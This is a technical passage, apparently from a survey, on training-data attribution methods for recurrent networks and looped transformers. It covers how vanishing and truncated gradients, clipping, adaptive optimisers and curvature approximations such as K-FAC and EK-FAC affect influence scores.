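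### Whether vanishing gradients make attribution fail

One argument for RNNRepair, a method for finding and fixing errors in recurrent networks, is that vanishing gradients make gradient-based attribution unreliable. On this view, if the gradient signal from early steps has vanished, attribution scores cannot show what the network learned from those steps.

For a network trained by plain gradient descent, a near-zero attribution score for an early word is mostly correct, because training used the same gradients. Suppose the decisive word in a film review comes at step 1, 19 steps before the end, and the recurrent weight is $w=0.5$. If step 1 contributes 0.0000019 to the gradient, it also moved the weight by only that amount per unit of learning rate, so the network learned almost nothing through the path from that word to the loss.

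*Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) points out that a near-zero derivative can mean either that the data contain no dependency between the two positions or that the network has failed to learn one. This ambiguity is a problem for someone trying to improve the network, but it matters less for attribution, which is concerned only with how the data affected this network.

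The objection is stronger when the gradients are computed at a different point in training from when the network learned. A network can learn a long-range dependency early and then saturate. At $h=0.99$ the factor $1-h^2$ in the Jacobian is about 0.02, so a path that carried a strong signal early in training may carry almost none at the end. A score computed from the final parameters would then miss real influence. Garima and colleagues advise saving checkpoints for TracIn while the loss is still falling, which reduces this risk.

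Influence functions can err in the opposite direction. Suppose that one direction in parameter space affects the loss only through a vanished path, so that every gradient along it carries a small factor $\epsilon$. The curvature along it is then roughly $\epsilon^2$, and with damping $\lambda$ the influence is proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon\cdot\epsilon}{\epsilon^2+\lambda}.$$

Without damping, $\epsilon$ cancels, and the vanished path counts as much as any other. The formula assumes that training reached the minimum, even in a direction where the loss falls slowly. With $\epsilon=0.001$, a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, gradient descent covers only about 0.1% of the distance to the minimum in that direction. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes more generally that influence functions leave out the details of training, including the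 optimiser's preference for some solutions over others. In this example, a damping of 0.001 gives nearly the right answer, but only because it happens to equal one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps.

Exploding gradients distort rankings more visibly. Two sequences that both have the gradient of 57.3 from the table have a dot product of about 3,280, while two with a gradient of 2 have a dot product of 4. A few sequences with such large gradients can fill the top of every ranking. Whether their high ranks are correct depends on what the training code did with their gradients.

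### Gradients that training cut short

Truncated backpropagation computes the gradient through only the last $k$ steps and drops the contributions of earlier steps. The forward pass still runs through every step, so the network's output depends on all of them, even though each weight update accounts for only the last $k$.

This gives a rule for TracIn that is easy to get wrong. The training gradient should be the truncated one, $g_k(z)$, because that is what moved the weights. The query gradient should be complete, because the query's loss responds to a change in the weights at every step:

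$$\text{score}=\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot g_k(z,\theta).$$

In the one-weight network with $w=0.9$ and $k=4$, the truncated gradient is 3.44 and the full gradient is 8.78. The correct product multiplies the two, giving 30.2. Using the full gradient for both factors gives 77.2, and using the truncated gradient for both gives 11.8. If truncation removed the same share of every sequence's gradient, neither mistake would change the ranking. The ranking changes when some sequences depend on distant steps and others do not.

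The amount of gradient that truncation removes in practice is best known for looped transformers, which apply one block of weights repeatedly to their own activations before they answer. Each step is a round of computation on the whole text rather than a position in it. According to Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, truncation is commonly used for looped language models. Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured the share of the gradient lost in nine of these models by dividing the length of the dropped part by the length of the whole gradient.

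| Model | Loops that training backpropagated through | Loss when keeping the last loop | Loss when keeping the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B, 32 loops | Last 8 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Parcae-140m, 16 loops | Last half | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| SmolLM2, converted to loop, 8 loops | Last 4 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops | Apparently all | 0.92 | 0 |

In Ouro, the backward signal grows towards the early loops, as in the $w=1.1$ column. Merin's figures are medians over single sequences and vary by up to 0.12 depending on the text.

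The effect of truncation also depends on how the input enters the network. Many looped models feed the embedded input into every loop. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that the layers before the loop then still receive gradient through the loops that truncation keeps. If the input enters only at the start, truncation cuts those layers off from the loss, and an attribution run that uses the same truncation would give them scores of zero. An LSTM reads each token at its own step, so truncation stops the loss at a given step from adjusting the embedding of a token more than $k$ steps back.

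### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

Gradient clipping is the usual cure for exploding gradients. When the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the optimiser shortens it to that length:

$$\tilde g=g\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big).$$

Clipping at a threshold of 5 shrinks the gradient's norm from 57.3 to 5 without changing its direction, so a TracIn score computed from the raw gradient overstates the effect of that training step more than elevenfold. Clipping usually acts on the gradient of a whole batch, so how much an example's gradient shrinks depends on the other examples in the batch. Multiplying each score by the clipping factor used in training would correct this if the factor had been recorded. In Merin's fine-tuning runs with full backpropagation, clipping took effect in nearly every step.

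Some recurrent-network code also clips inside the backward pass. The *FlashRNN* (2024) library can clip the term that contains the recurrent matrix after every time step, or set it to zero, which is faster but typically worsens convergence. Either option changes the gradient's direction as well as its length. Attribution code that recomputes the gradient with a standard library would include paths that training never used.

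Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose a query has gradient (1, 1) on two weights, example A has gradient (0.01, 0) and example B has (0, 0.1). B's dot product with the query is ten times A's. But if the recent gradient sizes for the two weights are 0.01 and 1, Adam rescales A's gradient to (1, 0) and leaves B's at (0, 0.1), so A had ten times as much effect on the query as B.

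The vanishing-gradient objection is partly right, because raw dot products of gradients tend to understate what the network learned through weights that matter mainly over long distances. These weights tend to have small gradients, but Adam enlarges their updates. Adam rescales each weight's total gradient, summed over time steps, so the rescaling cannot recover one step's vanished contribution when most of the gradient comes from other steps.

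One of Merin's experiments fits this account. Merin altered the converted SmolLM2 model so that truncating the gradient to the last loop dropped 0.65 of it instead of 0.36. An earlier curve predicted that truncation would lose 5 to 8% of the benefit of training the loop, but it lost at most about 1%. Merin's explanation is that truncation had mostly shrunk the gradient without changing its direction, and that Adam largely corrects for consistent shrinkage. Merin arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and a curve that used the same idea to predict the lost benefit did poorly on two other models.

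*MAGIC* (2025) avoids these approximations by differentiating through the whole training run, including the optimiser. This gives the exact influence function when the training procedure is smooth. For a run of $T$ steps, the method takes the equivalent of $T+T\log T$ training steps, so it suits models that are practical to train many times.

### Splitting TracIn by step

A single score can also hide contributions that cancel. If training on an example helps the query at one time step and hurts it equally at another, TracIn gives a score of zero. This correctly estimates the net effect on the loss, since all time steps share the same weights. But an example with no influence at any time step would also score zero, so the score would mislead anyone filtering data for its effect on one part of the computation.

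Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, introduced Step-Decomposed Influence to separate the steps. They take the query's contribution from loop $t$, written $c_t(q,\theta_k)$ at checkpoint $k$, and multiply it by the full training gradient:

$$\mathcal I_t(z,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot c_t(q,\theta_k),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal I_t(z,q)=\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q).$$

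The second equation holds exactly for the weights inside the loop, because the contributions add up to the query's gradient. It gives $T$ scores, one for each loop of the query's computation, that show where the training example had its effect. Splitting the training gradient instead shows which loops of the training computation the influence came from, and splitting both gradients gives a score for every pair of loops.

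The identity follows from the chain rule alone, so it would also hold for an LSTM, with $t$ as a position in the text. Kaissis and colleagues tested it only on looped transformers. An influence function is also linear in the query's gradient, so it splits in the same way, but its inverse curvature matrix mixes information from all the steps, which makes the parts harder to interpret.

Storing a full gradient for every example and every loop would take far too much memory. Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients during the backward pass, so the full versions never exist:

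1. For a weight matrix, the contribution of one loop is a sum over tokens of outer products $\delta_j a_j^\top$. The vector $a_j$ is the input to the matrix at token $j$, and $\delta_j$ is the backward signal at its output.
2. CountSketch compresses a vector to $m$ numbers. It assigns each entry to one of $m$ buckets at random, flips its sign at random, and adds up each bucket.
3. TensorSketch applies CountSketch to $a_j$ and $\delta_j$ separately and combines the two results by a circular convolution. This gives a sketch of the outer product without forming the matrix.
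4. Sketching is linear, so adding the sketches over tokens gives the sketch of the loop's contribution, and adding those over loops gives the sketch of the full gradient.

The dot product of two sketches equals, on average, the dot product of the two full gradients. Its variance is at most $(4/m^2+6/m)$ times the product of the two squared gradient lengths, so quadrupling $m$ roughly halves the error.

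On a looped model with 135 million parameters and 32 loops, a sketch size of 2,048 per weight tensor gave an error of 3.9% for the stepwise scores and 2.2% for TracIn. The largest batch that fit on one 48 GB GPU rose from 4 to 40. At that size, the scores took about 2.6 seconds longer per checkpoint than a forward pass alone.

These errors describe a whole table of scores rather than a typical entry. The test used random tokens and compared every sequence in a batch with every other and with itself. A sequence's score with itself is the squared length of its gradient, so these entries are probably the largest and dominate the percentage error. The variance bound depends on the lengths of the gradients rather than on their dot product, so the error can exceed the score when two gradients are nearly perpendicular, as is common for unrelated texts.

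The percentages also do not measure the effect of retraining, because they compare sketched scores with unsketched ones. Kaissis and colleagues state that their method measures how well gradients align along the training run, which alone does not show that removing an example would change the model's behaviour. They did not remove data and retrain. They also warn that with momentum or an adaptive optimiser, the scores measure gradient similarity and do not faithfully approximate what training did.

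### Parity and Sudoku

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Kaissis and colleagues trained a looped transformer with a single block on strings of up to about 20 bits, using one loop per bit. It was always right on 40-bit strings. For the string 0101…, the stepwise influence rose and fell with a period of four loops. The hidden state at the answer position also nearly repeated every four loops, forming four clusters that followed one another in a fixed order. Replacing the output layer with a lookup from cluster to answer gave the right answer on every held-out alternating string and on about 93% of ordinary test strings.

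This is good evidence that the network works through a small set of states, but weaker evidence that attribution is useful, because the same period appeared in the network's confidence in the right answer, which can be measured without any training data. The period is also expected, since the running parity of 0101… repeats the cycle 0, 1, 1, 0.

For Sudoku, Kaissis and colleagues trained on the easiest 80% of 10,000 puzzles and tested on the hardest 20%, which had 46 to 50 blank cells. Harder puzzles gained more from extra loops, and the total size of their stepwise scores faded more slowly over the loops. Median self-influence, the TracIn score of an example on itself, was about twice as high for hard training puzzles as for easy ones, which they interpret as more memorisation.

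In the Sudoku results, hard training puzzles had slightly more of their influence in the second half of the loops, at 25.3% against 24.3% on hard test puzzles. The difference is statistically significant but very small. Self-influence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with total influence on the test puzzles. Both quantities grow with the length of the puzzle's gradient, so some of that correlation would appear even if memorising a puzzle did not help with other puzzles.

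The ICML version of *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* lists detecting hidden cancellation among the method's uses, but the experiments in the February preprint include no worked example of it.

### Why the last loop dominated in a chat model

The largest test used a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, built on the open-source project Nanochat. Kaissis and colleagues measured the influence of its training data on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while running the model for 2 to 16 loops. However many loops the model ran, the influence grew almost exponentially towards the last one, which usually accounted for at least half of the total. They suggest that the model may keep an internal count of its loops, since it seems to process the last four differently.

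The one-weight network shows that no counter is necessary. With $w=0.5$ and a constant hidden state, the backward signal starts at the output and halves at every step, so the last step always contributes the most. It carries 52% of the gradient in a run of 5 steps and 50% in a run of 20. We still need to explain why the signal fades so quickly in the chat model when it did not in the Sudoku model, where the second half of the loops carried only about a quarter of the influence.

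One possible explanation for the pattern is that the chat model was trained with gradients from only the last four loops. Kaissis and colleagues removed this limit when they computed the scores, so the pattern is not simply a result of truncating gradients during scoring. Truncation during training could still contribute to it, though, because it affected the weights that were scored.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how truncation could have this effect. It compares models that were trained at a fixed depth of five loops and then run for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25% in the model trained with full backpropagation and by at most 2% in the one trained by backpropagating through only the last two loops. Truncation had made the loop settle near a fixed point, a state that further loops barely change. Near a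 stable fixed point, the contributions of earlier loops shrink geometrically. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) also derives this shrinkage for loops that pull nearby states together.

Merin's measurements also fit this pattern. The converted SmolLM2 models, which were also trained through their last four loops, lost about 2% of their gradient when Merin kept four loops. Two models by Huang and colleagues that were trained through all or nearly all of their five loops lost 29% and 39%.

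Other evidence counts against truncation as the cause. The chat model was trained with a random number of loops, four on average, so many training steps had nothing to truncate. In Merin's fine-tuning runs, the gradient also moved towards the last loops under full backpropagation, and on Parcae-140m it moved almost as much as under truncation. Gradients in the SmolLM2 models may also fade quickly because these models benefit little from looping. One settled after about two loops, and the other did no better than a version without looping. The chat model's accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving beyond four loops.

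Truncation is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. A direct test would be to train the same chat model with and without the four-loop limit and compare the stepwise scores.

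## Approximating curvature when weights are reused

An influence function multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For an LSTM with 10 million parameters, the matrix would have 100 trillion entries and take up about 400 terabytes. Researchers therefore either solve for the product directly, without building the matrix, or replace the matrix with an approximation that is easy to invert. Reused weights cause no special difficulty when solving for the product directly, but they violate an assumption of K-FAC, the most popular approximation, that each layer acts once per example.

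### Solving without the matrix

Let $v$ be the query's gradient. The goal is $H^{-1}v$, and solvers reach it through products of the form $Hu$, called Hessian-vector products. Automatic differentiation computes such a product without forming $H$, by differentiating the gradient's dot product with a fixed vector $u$:

$$Hu=\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\cdot u\big).$$

Each Hessian-vector product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. In a recurrent network, the second differentiation goes back through the same unrolled steps as the first, so the result includes every interaction between steps.

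Koh and Liang used a solver called LiSSA, which works with small random batches. It starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is the curvature on one batch, $\lambda$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is a step size small enough to keep the repetition stable. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ approaches the damped inverse times $v$.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that the solver's error shrinks geometrically. In a direction with curvature $c$, the fraction still missing after $J$ steps is $(1-\alpha(c+\lambda))^{J+1}$. If $\alpha(c+\lambda)$ is 0.001, it takes about 4,600 steps to bring this below 1%. Damping raises the smallest values of $c+\lambda$, so it also speeds up the solver. Each query needs only one run of the solver, followed by a dot product of the result with each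 training gradient.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The usual substitute for a Hessian with negative curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Let $u$ be the network's raw outputs, $J$ their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\Lambda$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $u$. The Hessian then splits into two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[J^\top\Lambda J\big]}_{G}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}\nabla^2_\theta u_k\Big]}_{R}.$$

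For the usual losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. The residual $R$ contains the network's curvature. It is negligible when the network fits every training example almost perfectly, because $\partial L/\partial u_k$ is then close to zero. Language models don't fit their training examples that closely because text isn't perfectly predictable, although their errors can partly cancel in the average.

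*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) gives another reason to drop $R$. In networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the entries of $R$ for pairs of weights in the same layer are zero. In the paper's example, $u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, the second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, and only the mixed derivative can be nonzero.

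Sharing the weights removes this guarantee. If $w_1=w_2=w$ and all the numbers are positive, then $u=w^2x$, whose second derivative with respect to $w$ is $2x$. The mixed derivative between the two layers is now part of the shared weight's own curvature. An LSTM lacks the guarantee even without weight sharing, because its activation functions are curved.

### K-FAC for an ordinary layer

Inverting $G$ still takes far too much computation for a large network. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the inversion feasible. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC as a training method in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015).

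An ordinary layer computes $s=Wa$ from $M$ inputs to $P$ outputs. With $\delta=\partial L/\partial s$, its gradient is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. Written as one long vector, this is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$, which contains every entry of $a$ multiplied by every entry of $\delta$. K-FAC then makes two approximations:

1. Ignore the curvature between layers, which leaves one block $G_\ell$ per layer.
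2. Treat the inputs and the backward signals as independent, so that the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]=A\otimes S.$$

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. Applying this inverse to a gradient matrix $V$ gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC therefore inverts two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices instead of one with a million rows.

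Estimating $S$ requires sampling labels from the model's own predictions. Using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues describe as less favourable. For a language model, the loss must also be the sum over tokens rather than the mean, or this sampling method no longer estimates $G$.

EK-FAC corrects the amount of curvature in each direction. K-FAC's eigenvectors come from those of $A$ and $S$, and its eigenvalues are products of an eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors, which form the matrix $Q$, and measures each eigenvalue directly as the average squared size of the sampled gradients $g$ in that direction:

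$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\big[(Q^\top g)_i^2\big].$$

Damping simply adds $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue.

### Where the independence assumption fails

A recurrent layer acts at $T$ steps, so its gradient is a sum of contributions $c_t=a_t\otimes\delta_t$. Its curvature is the second moment of that sum:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big)\Big(\sum_s c_s\Big)^{\!\top}\Big]=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[c_tc_t^\top\big]+\sum_{t\neq s}\mathbb E\big[c_tc_s^\top\big].$$

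With 512 positions, 512 terms pair a position with itself and 261,632 pair two different positions. Applying K-FAC as if each position were a separate example drops all 261,632 cross-position terms.

Suppose one weight is used at two steps, and each step's contribution has size 1. If the contributions have the same sign, the true value is $(1+1)^2=4$. If they have opposite signs, it is $(1-1)^2=0$. Treating the steps as independent gives $1^2+1^2=2$ in both cases.

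The one-weight recurrent network from the previous section shows how the error grows with memory. Over 20 steps, with a squared-error loss on the final state, the independent treatment gives these values:

| Recurrent weight | True curvature | Treating steps as independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 3,280 | 211 | 16 |

Grosse and colleagues expect correlations between tokens to be much stronger in some directions than in others. The resulting errors could change rankings, which would stay the same under small damping if every direction had the same error. Directions that encode grammatical roles might be almost independent from token to token, while those that encode a text's topic stay correlated over long distances. The curvature grows with $T$ if the tokens' contributions are independent and with $T^2$ if they are identical. If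 the contributions to the topic direction were identical across 512 tokens, treating them as independent would understate its curvature 512-fold and overstate influence through it by the same factor.

The approximation error also varies between layers. With sampled labels, the errors of separate predictions are uncorrelated, so a pair of positions contributes to the curvature only when one prediction depends on both uses of the weights. A recurrent network's output matrix has no such pairs because it acts once per prediction, while the recurrent matrix has many because each prediction depends on all earlier steps.

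### Three ways to handle the missing terms

*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions of K-FAC for shared weights. K-FAC-expand treats every position as a separate example, so it drops the terms that pair different positions. It suits models with a loss at every position. K-FAC-reduce averages the inputs over positions and sums the backward signals before multiplying them. It suits models with one loss per example, such as classifiers.

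The scalar case with two steps shows what each version gets right:

| Inputs | Backward signals | True value | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Reduce is correct when either the inputs or the backward signals are constant across positions. In the last row, both change sign together, and Reduce misses the curvature entirely.

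For a deep network of only linear layers with a squared-error loss, expand is exact when each position has its own loss and passes through the network separately, and reduce is exact when the network sums or averages the positions. Attention mixes positions, so expand is not exact even for a very simple transformer. An LSTM classifier that predicts from its last hidden state has one loss per sequence, which suggests using reduce, but it does not sum or average over its steps, so the proof does not cover it.

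Reduce is faster than expand. On CIFAR-10 with 1,024 images per batch, an update took 0.63 seconds with reduce and 1.36 with expand. For a small GPT-2 implementation, reduce took 70% as long as expand. However, when Eschenhagen and colleagues used the curvature to choose the strength of weight decay for a CIFAR-10 classifier, expand gave a lower test loss. With data augmentation, the loss was 0.24 for expand and 0.35 for reduce. In theory, reduce is the better choice for such a classifier, so exactness in linear networks is a poor guide to which version works better in practice.

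In *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Martens, Ba and Johnson (2018) keep the terms for pairs of time steps by modelling how contributions at different steps depend on each other. They assume a linear Gaussian chain, in which each step's contribution depends directly only on those of neighbouring steps. They then sum the terms for all pairs and invert the total in closed form.

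In a scalar chain with the same statistics at every step, let $\rho$ be the correlation between neighbours. Contributions $k$ steps apart then have correlation $\rho^k$, and over a long sequence the curvature approaches

$$T\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times the curvature of a single step. With $\rho=0.5$ this is three times the independent value, and with $\rho=-0.5$ it is a third. But dependence in such a chain has to fade. If every pair of 512 positions had a correlation of 0.1, as a shared topic might produce, the true value would be about 26,700 and the chain would give about 630. The full method works with vectors, so it can represent more than this scalar version, but the assumption is the same.

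This method needs statistics for neighbouring steps as well as single ones, and its inversion is more complicated. K-FAC code also tends to support only linear and convolutional layers, so someone with an LSTM may have to write the method from scratch. Martens and colleagues showed that the method trained recurrent networks significantly better than either SGD with momentum or Adam. This is limited evidence that it works well for attribution, because K-FAC may help training for reasons unrelated to how closely it matches the true curvature.

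Grosse and colleagues doubted that assumptions of this kind hold for transformers, and relied on EK-FAC's eigenvalues instead. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate $A$ and $S$ as if all tokens were independent.
2. Compute their eigenvectors.
3. Measure the eigenvalues with the full gradient of each sequence, summed over its tokens.

The summed gradient contains all the pairs, so the estimated curvature along each eigenvector is correct on average. In the scalar case there is only one direction, so EK-FAC gets all four rows of the table right. With more directions, the eigenvectors still come from treating tokens as independent. Correlations between tokens can then create curvature that links two eigenvectors, and EK-FAC omits these links.

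EK-FAC also takes another pass through the data and much more memory. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores $M/P+P/M+1$ numbers per weight. For a typical transformer layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, that is 5.25 numbers per weight. An LSTM's recurrent matrix would have the same overhead, because it has the same shape when its gates and candidate update are stacked. Splitting it into four square matrices would reduce this to 3, but would ignore the curvature between them.

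Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the transformer's multilayer perceptrons and held attention fixed. In a recurrent network, holding the recurrent matrix fixed would remove the most difficult block, but it would also exclude the weights that carry information between steps. Nothing in the procedure rules out applying EK-FAC to that matrix, since backpropagation through time supplies the summed gradient that step 3 requires.

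### Arnoldi iteration

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, avoid assumptions about layers and positions altogether. They use Hessian-vector products to find the directions in which the loss curves most:

1. Start with a random vector $u$ and compute $Hu$, $H^2u$ and so on, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is Arnoldi iteration.
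2. Express the Hessian in terms of these vectors, which gives a small matrix, and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$.
3. Keep the $k$ eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value.
4. Score a training example by projecting both gradients onto the directions that remain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(e_i\cdot\nabla L(q))\,(e_i\cdot\nabla L(z))}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first three steps happen once per model, and the projections don't require storing full gradients. Schioppa and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier trained on 14 million images and a sequence-to-sequence model (one that turns one text into another) trained on 100 million examples. Both were transformers, with up to 300 million parameters. They report that the method was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than LiSSA and ten times faster than TracIn, with similar or better accuracy.

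The method needed no new approximation to move from images to text, because a Hessian-vector product already includes the terms that pair different positions. The same should hold for an LSTM. However, the method discards every direction of low curvature, although the inverse Hessian gives those directions the most weight. Schioppa and colleagues defend this by arguing that training moves mostly along directions of high curvature and that noise in the Hessian causes the largest errors where curvature is low. For a recurrent network, the discarded directions would include paths whose gradients have vanished, so the method would affect them much as damping does.

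They measured accuracy indirectly, with the switched-label test that Garima and colleagues used for TracIn. On a network with about 3,000 parameters, the approximation found more of the switched labels than the exact Hessian did, provided it used enough directions. They attribute this to eigenvalues near zero, which make the exact inverse unstable. A method can therefore do well on this test without estimating the inverse curvature accurately.

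### Software for recurrent layers

Hessian-vector products are mathematically valid for an LSTM, but the standard code often cannot compute them. On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch runs LSTMs through cuDNN, which fuses many operations into one fast routine. That routine provides first derivatives but not second derivatives, so a Hessian-vector product stops with an error. It also cannot compute gradients in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off, so anyone computing attribution scores has to stay in training mode and set dropout to zero by hand.

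There are three common workarounds:

- Switch off cuDNN during the forward pass. The layer then supports second derivatives, but it usually runs much more slowly and stores more intermediate results.
- Write the LSTM as a loop over ordinary linear layers. This is also slow, but it gives access to every step.
- Approximate the product from two ordinary gradients, which works with the fast routine:

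$$Hu\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon u)-\nabla L(\theta-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}.$$

The third option is sensitive to rounding error, so it needs a well-chosen $\epsilon$ and at least 32-bit numbers. It also computes products with the Hessian, including any negative curvature, rather than with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

K-FAC requires only first derivatives, but it needs the inputs and backward signals at each step, which the fused routine does not expose. With an explicit loop, each linear layer runs $T$ times per sequence. Code written for image classifiers may overwrite a layer's recorded values at each step, which would produce a plausible-looking matrix built from a single time step.

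Attribution also needs a separate gradient for each example, whereas backpropagation normally returns the total for a batch. Tools that vectorise this calculation can fail on the fused LSTM. Running one sequence at a time always works but wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Opacus, a PyTorch library for privacy-preserving training, contains an LSTM rebuilt from linear layers to provide per-example gradients. Storing these gradients takes a lot of memory, about 2.6 gigabytes for 64 sequences and 10 million parameters.

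If a score needs only the dot product of two gradients, it isn't necessary to store either one. For one weight matrix,

$$\Big(\sum_t a_t\otimes\delta_t\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_s a'_s\otimes\delta'_s\Big)=\sum_{t,s}(a_t\cdot a'_s)(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s).$$

With 50 steps, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the right-hand side takes about 5 million multiplications, compared with 50 million to form one of the gradients. The advantage disappears for long texts because the number of pairs of steps grows with the square of the length.

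### How much a better approximation helps

Hong and colleagues tested whether more accurate curvature produces better scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so that they could compute the exact Hessian. To measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 networks on each, 5,000 in total. They used no damping because it would have made the differences between methods harder to see.

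More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton with one block per layer, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The next table divides the whole gap between the Hessian and K-FAC into steps, for networks with eight layers:

| Approximation added | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
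|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| One block per layer | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the LDS loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's eigenvalues account for most of both the error and the loss in attribution. Their figures support this for the error in most settings, but the eigenvalues accounted for only 18% to 46% of the LDS loss in every setting. By 1,000 epochs the methods differed much less, so the percentages in the last column are shares of a smaller gap.

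The experiments also weaken a theoretical argument for EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound that depends only on EK-FAC's eigenvalues, assuming that its eigenvectors are exact. Hong and colleagues found that the eigenvectors matched the true ones less closely in deeper networks. In language models, even the benefit of correcting the eigenvalues is uncertain. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from K-FAC when they compared it with other scores on grammar and facts, although they used compressed gradients.

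None of the digit networks reused weights, and Hong and colleagues name weight sharing as one reason their results may not carry over to other architectures. Their depth experiments still suggest a risk for recurrent networks, because the curvature between layers grew strongly as depth increased from one layer to eight. Unrolling a recurrent network turns its steps into layers that share the same weights, so the curvature between layers corresponds to the terms that pair different steps.

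There appears to be no published measurement of how far K-FAC or EK-FAC differs from the exact curvature of an LSTM, although one may exist in the literature on training methods. Making this measurement would take little computing power, because an LSTM layer with 8 inputs and 16 hidden units has 1,600 parameters and its full curvature matrix fits in about 10 megabytes. Repeating the digit experiment on such a network with sequences of increasing length would show how much the dropped terms matter and whether EK-FAC recovers them.

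## What the first tests on LSTMs and GRUs found

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tried attribution methods on LSTMs and GRUs, mostly small text classifiers. By the measures they used, the methods worked about as well as on image classifiers and had the same faults. But in several experiments, the groups computed scores from the final layer alone. A sequence classifier applies that layer once per text, so those experiments avoided the problems that reused weights cause.

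### Representer points on photographs and film reviews

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) divides a classifier's output into one contribution per training example. Let $f_i$ be the features that reach the final layer for example $i$, and $\Theta$ that layer's weights, so the class scores are $\Phi_i=\Theta f_i$. The method requires training with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$ on these weights.

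1. Train until the gradient with respect to $\Theta$ is zero: $\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\Phi_i}f_i^\top+2\lambda\Theta=0$.
2. Solve for the weights: $\Theta=\sum_i\alpha_if_i^\top$, with $\alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\Phi_i}$.
3. Multiply by the query's features: $\Phi_q=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(f_i\cdot f_q)$.

Each term of the last sum is a representer value. It is large if the model still has a large error on the training example and the example's features resemble the query's. A positive value raises the class score and a negative one lowers it. If a model was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit its final layer with the penalty to reproduce the model's own outputs. The decomposition is exact, but it treats the features as fixed, whereas removing an example and retraining would change them too.

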